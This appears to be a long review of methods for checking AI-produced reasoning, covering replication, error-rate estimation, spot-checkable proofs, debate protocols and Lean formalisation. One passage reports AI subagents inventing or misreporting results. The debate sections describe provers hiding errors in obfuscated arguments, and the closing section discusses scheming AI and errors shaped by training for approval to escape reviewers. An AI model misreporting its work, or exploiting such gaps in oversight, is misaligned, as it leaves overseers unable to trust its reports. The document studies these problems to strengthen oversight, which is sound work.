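The last row matters most for work at the limit of anyone's ability. Two parties who are each wrong more often than right still deserve some trust when they agree, provided the question has many possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, their agreement is evidence against the answer. For two equally good parties, agreement raises the chance that their answer is right only if each is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, that is, if 1 − *a* is greater than *a*/*w*. So a replicator should ask for a number or a construction where possible, rather than just a verdict.

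The same formula shows why the replicator should work blind. In the example with five wrong answers, suppose she sees the original answer and copies it half of the time. About 5.6 per cent of the agreed answers are then wrong, more than twenty times the share when she works blind.

Suppose the second system's 250 disagreements with the original, out of 10,000 proofs, are all about whether the theorem holds. If the two systems are equally good and err independently, each must be wrong about 1.27 per cent of the time, because 2 × 0.0127 × 0.9873 is about 0.025. The original would then have given about 127 wrong verdicts, and all but one or two of them would be among the 250 disagreements. Experts who reconcile those 250 would correct nearly every wrong verdict, whereas a random audit of 300 proofs would find about four.

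That is the strongest case for replication, but it assumes that the parties err independently, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared training may not. Even without shared training, errors can coincide because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that in the five-answer example nobody errs on half of the questions and each party errs on 20 per cent of the rest. The average error rate is still 10 per cent, but the parties agree on a wrong answer twice as often.

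Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, measured a similar effect among AI checkers that voted separately on a chatbot's replies. In one test the chatbot had to keep a password secret, and a reply passed if at least four of six checkers approved it. A formula that treated all bad replies as equally easy to catch predicted that 2.2 per cent of the passed replies would be bad. A formula that allowed for differences between replies predicted 4.2 per cent, and the observed rate was 3.2 per cent. On a mathematics task, the simpler formula predicted 15.5 per cent and the observed rate was 15.6 per cent. The two formulas' predictions move further apart as more checkers are added. For a failure rate of one in a trillion on the mathematics task, the simpler formula predicts that a checked answer would cost about 50 times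 as much as an unchecked one, while the other predicts 109 times as much, and a test on 1,000 replies is too small to show which is more accurate.

### Error rates without reference answers

The agreement formula uses the parties' error rates, and measuring those rates normally requires reference answers. Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because they often can't be sure who has a disease. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined standard of truth. They warn against treating one observer, such as a senior clinician, as infallible, because this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. The same bias affects comparisons of people with machines. If a human expert is wrong on 5 per cent of questions and her answers serve as the reference, a perfect AI system will appear to be wrong on the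 same 5 per cent.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to evaluate two tests without treating either as the standard. When both tests examine the same people, the results fill a table with four cells, which provide three independent proportions. These are too few to determine the five unknowns: the share of people who have the disease, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in a second population with a different share of disease, that population adds three more proportions but only one more unknown, giving six equations for six unknowns.

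Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in an American school district and a sanatorium.

| Mantoux / Tine | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| + / + | 14 | 887 |
| + / − | 4 | 31 |
| − / + | 9 | 37 |
| − / − | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

From these counts alone, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.68 per cent of the school group and 71.68 per cent of the sanatorium group had the disease. The Mantoux test had a sensitivity of 96.61 per cent and a specificity of 99.33 per cent. For the Tine test the figures were 96.88 and 98.41 per cent. To see how the estimates fit the table, take the children who were positive on both tests. Most were true cases that both tests caught, and a very few were healthy children whom both tests flagged by mistake:

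0.0268 × 0.9661 × 0.9688 + 0.9732 × 0.0067 × 0.0159 = 0.0252.

Multiplying this by 555 gives 14.0 children, which matches the 14 in the table. The same calculation gives 4.0 and 9.0 for the two groups with conflicting results.

The match is not evidence that the assumptions hold, because a model with six unknowns can usually fit six proportions exactly. A better test came from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0 per cent of them and the Tine test 3.3 per cent, close to the model's estimates of 3.4 and 3.1 per cent. The patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, so the check is not fully independent.

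*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists what the method assumes:

- There are at least two populations, and, as Hui and Walter require, the disease is more common in one than in the other.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every population.
- Among people with the same true condition, the errors of one test are unrelated to the errors of the other.

The calculation has a second solution that swaps the sick and healthy people. To exclude it, researchers have to assume that at least one test is better than chance.

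When the method is applied to AI reasoning, a wrong proof corresponds to a sick patient, and two checkers correspond to the two tests. The two populations might be proofs of routine exercises and proofs of research-level claims. The share of wrong proofs surely differs between these groups, as the method requires. But errors in research-level proofs are probably also harder to spot, which would break the second assumption, that each checker is equally accurate in both populations. Hui and Walter considered the third assumption, that the tests err independently, reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A human reading and an attempt at formalisation are closer to meeting that condition than two readings by similar models.

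With three parties, one population is enough. On yes-or-no questions the calculation is short if each party is equally likely to err whichever answer is true. Two parties agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*).

Suppose the first and second parties agree on 86 per cent of questions, the first and third on 77 per cent, and the second and third on 74 per cent. The left-hand sides are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2*a*)² = 0.81, so the first party errs on 5 per cent of questions. The same method gives 10 per cent for the second party and 20 per cent for the third, so all three error rates can be calculated without knowing any of the correct answers.

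Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the general method, for any number of raters and for questions with more than two answers. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority answer to each question, and uses it to estimate the raters' error rates. It then uses those error rates to calculate how probable each answer is, uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Suppose the first of the three parties above says that a theorem holds and the other two say that it doesn't. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, "yes" gets a weight of 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019 and "no" gets 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.036, so the probability of "no" is 65 per cent. In the next update, this question counts as 0.65 of an error for the first party and 0.35 of an error for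 each of the others.

The method assumes that each rater has fixed error rates across all questions, that raters err independently given the true answer, and that they are, on the whole, better than chance. In an early application, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, had ten anaesthetists judge from records whether 200 patients were fit for surgery. The researchers estimated each patient's "true" category and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimist to pessimist.

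Researchers now use the method on AI systems. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies it to four AI readers that sort administrative texts into three classes, and *ExeCRE* (2026) treats competing computer programs as the raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when at least three AI raters of varying reliability agree only modestly. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a simpler version that gives each model one reliability and treats all wrong answers as equally likely, as the agreement formula does. It states that independence is an assumption.

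Agreement with the consensus can track accuracy closely. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four AI models, each in two modes, reported which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. One model matched the majority answer 97.2 per cent of the time and was correct 97.0 per cent of the time. For the weakest, the figures were 44.2 and 43.0 per cent. Across all eight combinations of model and mode, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.998. However, the most common answer was correct on most charts. On one chart, every symbol pointed right, the direction the models already favoured, so they could agree and be correct without reading it.

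All of these methods will also produce an error rate for questions that have no true answer. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. The agreement equation converts this to an error rate of about 15 per cent for each committee. But about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, so much of that 15 per cent may reflect differences in taste rather than errors.

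### Untrusted volunteers

Volunteer computing projects faced a practical version of the problem because they divided computations among strangers' computers. SETI@home, for example, used volunteers' machines to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* examines how such a project could get correct results if some volunteers deliberately returned false ones. In its model, a fraction *f* of the machines are saboteurs, and each saboteur falsifies each piece of work it receives with a fixed probability.

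One defence is voting, in which the project hands out the same piece of work until *m* machines return matching results. The share of wrong results that survive is roughly (*cf*)^*m*, where *c* is between 1.7 and 4. Errors fall exponentially as *m* grows, but the machines do all the work at least twice.

Spot-checking is cheaper. The project checks each machine's results at random with probability *q*, and if it catches a false one, it discards everything that machine has submitted and bans it. This multiplies the total work by only 1/(1 − *q*). Even if the saboteurs choose how often to cheat so as to do the most damage, the average error rate stays below roughly

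*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/(*qne*),

where *n* is the number of pieces each machine receives and *e* is about 2.718. With a fifth of the machines sabotaging, a tenth of the work checked and 50 pieces per machine, the bound is 1.8 per cent. Doubling *n* only halves it, so spot-checks alone are a slow way to reach very low error rates.

Sarmenta's main proposal combines the two. The project gives each result a *credibility*, the probability that it is right given all the evidence so far, and keeps assigning the piece to more machines until the credibility passes a threshold. If the threshold is 99.9 per cent, at most 0.1 per cent of the accepted results are wrong on average. A result from a machine that has passed *k* spot-checks has a credibility of at least

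1 − *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/(*ke*).

Matching results from two machines with credibilities *C* and *D* have a joint credibility of

*CD* / [*CD* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *D*)],

which is the agreement formula for a question with one wrong answer. With *f* at 20 per cent, an untested machine has a credibility of 80 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent, the project needs matching results from five untested machines, or one result from a machine that has passed 92 spot-checks, or matching results from two machines that have passed three each. A few checks with known answers therefore make each repetition much more valuable.

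Sarmenta simulated 200 machines, a fifth of them saboteurs, working through ten batches of 10,000 pieces of work. Reaching an error rate of one in a million would have required more than 32 times the original work with voting alone, but only about three times with the combined method.

An AI version would mix problems with known answers into the open ones, have other systems redo some of the work, and keep a running estimate of each system's credibility. The guarantee would be weaker than in Sarmenta's scheme for two reasons. Sarmenta assumes that saboteurs cheat at the same rate on every piece of work, but AI systems err more on hard problems, and the problems with known answers are likely to be easier. Also, a project can ban one volunteer and keep the others, but if one copy of an AI model fails a check, every other copy is equally suspect.

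### People and AI systems on the same question

Parallel replication assumes a replicator competent to attempt the question. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents are competent to attempt open-ended research questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data given to a tabular model have drifted from what the model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

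The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas, a small case of unforced agreement. But the agents dropped their best ideas after weak tests on small or artificial data. The detector agent considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper and had worked on the original, called the inference "a huge leap".

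If someone had used that agent to check a human team's working detector, the two would have disagreed, and the experts would have spent their time tracing the disagreement to a bad replicate. A weak replicator produces many false alarms, although its agreement is still useful evidence, as the table of error rates shows.

The evidence is thin. The study consisted of five runs on two questions: two pilots that the team thought too poor to send to the authors, the two graded runs, and a repeat of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed many of the same faults. Even if the two questions had been drawn at random, two failures in two attempts would be compatible with a success rate as high as 78 per cent. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already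 known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to run newer models on more papers, and mention a parallel study in the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues, in which experts compare AI-written papers with published originals.

The agents did much better on well-defined work. The main agent was instructed to double-check its subagents (copies to which it delegated tasks), and it caught all five cases the researchers found in which subagents invented or misreported results. For now, this favours using AI replicators for single steps and calculations with definite answers, and leaving whole research questions to people.

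## The case for reasoning built to be spot-checked

Random audits and blind second attempts can be applied to reasoning in whatever form the AI produced it. A third group of researchers wants to change that form so that a small check can support a conclusion about the whole argument. In an ordinary argument, one bad step can ruin the conclusion while every other step is correct, so a reader who samples a few steps will probably miss the error. These researchers want AI systems to present their work in a form where an error anywhere shows up almost everywhere, or where an opponent has already narrowed the dispute to one point.

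### One bad step in two hundred

Suppose each step of an argument has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, independently of the others. A 200-step argument is then sound with probability 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent. The chance of a fatal error would have to fall to about one in 20,000 per step for the whole argument to have a 99 per cent chance of being sound.

Checking a sample of the steps helps very little. If one step in a 200-step argument is wrong, a reader who checks 20 steps has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and she would have to check 190 for a 95 per cent chance. If she checks 20 and all are correct, the probability that the whole argument is sound rises only from 37 to 41 per cent, because the other 180 steps are as doubtful as before.

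The October 2026 study by Bańka and Chudziak turns this arithmetic into a rule for how much checking a document needs. They calculate the *predictive value of a pass*, the probability that a document is free of errors given that it passed a partial check. If a share *p* of documents is free of errors, and a flawed document passes with probability *q*, the predictive value is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*].

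A reviewer can set a target for the probability that a document which passes is sound, then work out how many checks that requires. In the earlier example, where half of all documents contain two false claims, raising the target from 80 to 90 per cent requires *q* to be at most one in nine. That takes 7 checks in a document of 10 claims and 53 in a document of 80. If accepting a flawed document does nine times as much harm as accepting a sound one does good, 90 per cent is the break-even point. At the same target, a 200-step proof that is equally likely to be sound or to have one bad step needs 178 checks.

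Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial documents assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of factual claims. For each setting, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 flawed documents and simulated 20 audits of each. With five checks and two false claims, lengthening the documents from 10 to 80 claims lowered the predictive value of a pass from 82 to 53 per cent, barely above the reviewer's starting 50 per cent. When the number of false claims grew in proportion to the length, the predictive value fell only to 76 per cent. The simulated auditor never misjudged a claim, so the experiment mainly confirms the arithmetic, and real reviewers would do worse.

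Checking every listed step can't reveal what the author left out. A proof by cases may omit a case even though every line is true. A medical analysis may be correct throughout and still measure the wrong outcome. Someone has to check separately whether the steps together establish the conclusion and whether that conclusion answers the original question.

### Checks that reach every part

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simple way to check a calculation without redoing it. His method tests a claim that multiplying two square tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, gives a third matrix *C*. For example, *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed *C* has 51 in place of 50.

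1. **Toss coins.** The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, with one entry for each column. Suppose it is (1, 1).
2. **Multiply in stages.** *B* times *r* is (11, 15), and *A* times that is (41, 93).
3. **Multiply the claim.** *C* times *r* is (41, 94).
4. **Compare.** The two results differ, so the claim is false.

Of the four possible lists, (1, 1) and (0, 1) expose this error, and (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. The test catches any wrong product at least half of the time. To see why, let *D* be the true product minus the claimed one. If the claim is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry in some row and column. Once the coins for all the other columns have landed, switching this column's coin from 0 to 1 changes the row's total by the nonzero entry, so at most one of the two outcomes can make the total zero and hide the error. Twenty independent rounds therefore miss a wrong product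 less than once in a million times.

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of Freivalds' test take at most 60 million. A checker could instead use 60 million multiplications to recompute 60,000 of the million entries in *C*, but she would have only a 6 per cent chance of finding a single wrong one. Freivalds' test is much more likely to detect the error because it uses every entry of *C*. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever did the multiplication, but she must toss the coins after receiving *C*, because anyone who knew *r* beforehand could construct a wrong answer that passes.

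Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such tests, called program checking, in the late 1980s. A program checker tests one of a program's answers by running the same program on related questions. Suppose a program reports that two networks, *G* and *H*, differ in more than the names of their nodes. The checker secretly picks one of them, shuffles its node names, and runs the program to see whether it reports that the result matches *G*. If the networks really differ, a correct program always gives the expected answer. If they are the same apart from node names, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either one, so the program gives the expected answer only half of the time. After twenty rounds, the probability that a wrong answer passes is below one in a million.

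In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed how to encode a theorem and its formal proof so that a checker has to read only a tiny part. Later researchers called such encodings *probabilistically checkable proofs*. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that in the strongest versions, reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful test, which the checker can repeat.

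The encoding relies on a property of polynomials, formulas such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. Suppose a proof's content is 200 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 199 passes through all of them, and the author writes down its values at 20,000 points. Changing one of the original numbers gives a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 199 points, so at least 19,801 of the 20,000 values, or 99 per cent, change. The checker also tests at random points that the values come from one polynomial and satisfy equations expressing the rules of proof.

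### Why ordinary arguments lack the redundancy

Most arguments state each step once, so replacing a true sentence on page 40 with a false one changes nothing on the other pages. An author can't solve this simply by encoding the argument as a polynomial, because that requires an exact mathematical rule for what counts as a correct step. No such rule exists for a claim such as "this study has no serious flaws", which can only be tested by asking a competent person.

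Computer scientists represent that person as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions but nobody can look inside. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors point out that the main theorems about efficient checking, including the one on probabilistically checkable proofs, are false for computations that consult an oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the intuition behind a recent impossibility result. If a conclusion depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the checker has to verify them all.

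Chen and her co-authors also construct a method for *robust* computations, whose results stay the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The method lets one untrusted AI system convince a checker who needs only about 1/ε human judgments, up to a constant factor. If the conclusion can tolerate errors in 5 per cent of the judgments, the checker needs a fixed multiple of 20 judgments, however long the argument is. This version's guarantee holds against a cheating system with limited computing power.

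Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several judges and taking the majority answer. This helps less than it seems when every step in a chain is necessary. Suppose 15 people judge each of 200 steps. Eight wrong judgments on the same step are enough to overturn the conclusion, so the chain is robust to at most 7 wrong judgments out of 3,000. Then 1/ε is more than 400, twice the number of steps. The majority vote makes the verdict on each step more reliable, but the conclusion still depends on all 200. A spot-checker needs surplus evidence, such as 60 separate studies where 40 would have been enough.

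### Debate over one disputed point

Debate uses an opponent to make up for the missing redundancy. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge can concentrate on the point where they disagree.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which neither the debaters nor the judge needs unrealistic computing power. In the simplest protocol, the first system writes out its whole argument, the second names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In another protocol, the first system states where the argument stands at its midpoint, and the second chooses the half it disputes. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains, which takes eight rounds for a 200-step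 argument.

If human judgments are consistent, a system that defends the correct answer and follows the protocol always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as the argument grows.

The 2023 paper has a separate protocol for judgments that vary from person to person. In its example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in it. If a second system objects, the judge puts the question to raters, and the first system wins if the observed share is close enough to three-quarters. This works well only if small changes in the raters' opinions cause small changes in the final answer. The number *K* is the largest possible ratio of the change in the answer to the change in opinions. The human effort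 grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. However, the constants are far from practical. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step.

The guarantees rest on three assumptions. First, a person with enough time must be able to check the full written argument, so the protocol saves effort but does not extend what people can judge in principle. Second, the AI systems must predict human judgments very accurately. Third, people must be right about the step they check, since the paper leaves open what happens if their judgments are wrong on some questions. Debate also assumes that a single disputed point can settle the question, which fails when the answer can be seen only by taking many pieces of evidence together.

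The second system must also be able to find the error, and the first system can make this very hard. Suppose the first system claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. To support this, it divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both systems can quickly check with a standard test that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one requires factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The second system can therefore detect that the argument is wrong but can't locate the error. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

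*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the second system win without finding the error. The first system, the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims, but the second, the estimator, only has to state how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgment settles the last one. The prover earns points in proportion to the errors it exposes in the estimator's probabilities.

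In the prime number example, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither system can identify which. The estimator gives every subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, the estimator is off by only one point, and the prover receives almost no reward.

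The paper proves that an honest estimator does well on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win if its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's chance of being wrong by at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion needs support from a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 200 steps of a proof to be correct, ρ is 200. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The paper's first version contained an error in the main theorem, which three of its authors found and corrected by changing the definition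 of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that drops the probabilities. The second system can either show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, which defeats the argument, or choose a subclaim at random for further debate. Suppose the first system says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so a random pick finds one of them about a quarter of the time. If the first system says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single bad paper could change the result, and the second system would have to check all 50.

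This protocol works for each question, not just on average, and each system does best by being honest, whatever the other does. In a three-level debate where each claim splits into 99 subclaims and ρ = 4, one run exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64. About 190 runs are therefore enough for 95 per cent confidence, although the full argument has nearly a million final subclaims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

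That limit matters a great deal for mathematics, because every step in an ordinary proof is necessary and ρ therefore equals the number of steps. Repeatedly dividing the proof in half doesn't help. ρ is 2 in each round, which multiplies to 256 over eight rounds, so the method is no better than picking steps at random. Debate saves human time on such a proof only if the second system can find the bad step by itself, which the 2023 protocol assumes it can.

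### How debate has done in tests

Recent experiments have used much simpler debates than these theories describe. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from non-experts. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI system argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve.

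Debate clearly helped, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by having about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Debate did not consistently help AI judges. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance.

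*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, could agree or object, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations.

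Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, even though the theoretical guarantees depend on that exchange. Almost all of the benefit in these tests came from a single independent critique. The rebuttals may have made no difference because the problems were short and the judge could see the whole solution. An argument of 10,000 steps, where the judge can't read everything, would be a better test of narrowing a dispute to one point.

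### Formalisation and what remains for people to read

The steps of a formal proof don't need random checks, because a computer checks all of them. If the author leaves out a case, the proof won't pass. People still have to read the theorem statement and the definitions it uses.

The part of the work that a person needs to read can be small. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen et al., 2026) describes a project on Brownian motion (a model of random movement) whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool that looks for the parts affecting the theorem's meaning selects 14 for a person to read.

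Those few items need careful reading, because Lean accepts any statement that is grammatically correct. A faulty formalisation, or *misformalisation*, may drop a condition, change a bound or make the theorem trivially true (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026, *SAGE*). In one case from LeanReviewBench, an error in a definition combined with the other conditions to force every random quantity in a theorem to be zero, so the formal statement covered only a case of no interest.

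Even specialists often make mistakes when translating theorems into Lean. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal by hand. After reviewing every translation in depth, they had AI systems look for mistakes and checked the findings themselves.

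| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Condition missing from the published paper | 7 |
| Mistake in the formalisation | 11 |

So 22 per cent of the formalisations were still wrong after human review, not counting mistakes the AI audits also missed. The team began with the statements that were easiest to formalise, so the rate for typical research papers could be higher. The missing conditions in the published papers were mostly trivial. For example, one theorem's bound includes a logarithm that is zero in the smallest case, which makes the inequality false there.

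By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, which Browning's team had already corrected. A proof is useful evidence that a misformalisation hasn't made the theorem false, because a false theorem normally can't be proved. But a proof doesn't rule out a misformalisation that makes the theorem too weak, since that only makes the proof easier.

Browning and colleagues also report that the FormalConjectures repository, which consists mostly of open problems stated in Lean, contains 3,604 statements and has received 511 fixes for misformalisations. The 14 per cent ratio of fixes to statements isn't an error rate, because some statements may have needed several fixes and others may contain mistakes nobody has found.

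Automatic formalisation is less reliable still. Hirtz and colleagues tested their system on 300 competition problems without showing it the solutions. For 50.3 per cent of the problems, its first attempt produced a statement that Lean accepted and an AI judge considered faithful, compared with 26.7 per cent for an earlier specialised model. At least one of four attempts succeeded for 73.3 per cent of the problems, but someone still has to recognise which attempt is the good one.

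LeanReviewBench measures how well AI systems do this. It contains 197 formalisations from 18 Lean projects, 110 of them unfaithful to the original mathematics. That share doesn't show how common misformalisation is, because the researchers searched the projects' histories for suspicious changes. The most common fault was a missing or altered condition, and the researchers also point to this kind of fault in a formalisation that OpenAI released.

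The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7 per cent of the cases correctly. It caught 81 per cent of the unfaithful formalisations and wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of the faithful ones. A different prompt raised the share it caught to 93 per cent but produced many more false alarms. If 22 per cent of a new set of formalisations were wrong and the model did equally well on them with the first prompt, about 6 per cent of those it passed would still be wrong. The true figure could be higher, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers, and the two models may miss the same faults. People reviewed only the cases Astra was unsure about.

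A failed formalisation is also much weaker evidence than a successful one. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write proofs in ordinary language with a matching Lean command for each step, then used Lean to check each step. A separate AI judge reviewed a sample of the proofs without seeing Lean's results. It disputed 1 of 52 proofs that had passed, but found no error in 20 of 47 that had failed. Many sound steps fail because the AI system writing the proof chose the wrong Lean command. If auditors counted every failed formalisation as a wrong proof, they would greatly overstate the error rate.

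Formalisation is also still out of reach for much of mathematics. Browning and colleagues rated 207 recent papers by how hard it would be to formalise just the statement of the main theorem. They put 74 in the two hardest groups and formalised none of those, because Lean's mathematical library still lacks many of the necessary definitions.

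## The case that the worst errors escape both methods

Sceptics accept the arithmetic behind random audits and blind second attempts, but object that both methods count only errors that somebody can recognise, by reading the work or by noticing that two attempts disagree. If the most damaging errors look correct to every reader and turn up in every attempt, both methods will give a low error rate and leave them in place.

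Bowkis and colleagues develop this argument for AI systems that do alignment research. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents works with people to study whether the next generation is safe. Their work produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next system is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is high enough, the developer releases the new system, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not sabotaging the research, so their argument concerns honest mistakes.

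### Work that people misjudge

A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, but people may still judge it well. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although it is difficult to write a rule for doing so. Hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

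Systematic errors harm an audit much more than random ones. If each reader is independently wrong 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 15 readers is almost always right. But if 80 per cent of qualified readers hold the same mistaken view, a panel of 15 will endorse it more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a single reader.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. A random audit of physics papers in 1880 would have passed papers that relied on the aether, even with the best physicists of the day as auditors. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

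Science usually corrects itself through further experiments, though Bowkis and colleagues think this works better in physics than in psychology. Correction also requires that the mistake do limited damage in the meantime. Charlie Griffin, also of the AI Security Institute, makes this point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Some tasks have safe feedback, which lets researchers try something, observe the outcome and update. If a developer releases a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment, the harm may come before anyone can learn from the mistake.

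This part of the argument applies much less to mathematics, where a specialist who finds a gap in a proof can usually convince other specialists that the gap is real.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to find

Human research also contains errors that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more of them in AI research. The first is that AI systems are trained for human approval. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers and 100 are wrong. Eighty contain obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and 20 contain subtle ones, which they catch 10 per cent of the time. The reviewers flag 74 of the 100 wrong papers, a sensitivity of 74 per cent. The developer then trains the system to avoid whatever reviewers flag. If this removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and a tenth of the subtle ones, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain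 in the next 1,000 papers. The reviewers still catch the same share of each kind, but they now flag only about 9 of the 26 wrong papers, so their sensitivity has fallen to 35 per cent.

An auditor who corrected the new count with the old sensitivity would estimate 12 wrong papers when there were actually 26. The training still helped, since there were 100 wrong papers before it. For AI research to end up worse than human research, as Bowkis and colleagues think it could, the system would also have to take on harder work or produce more subtle errors than people do.

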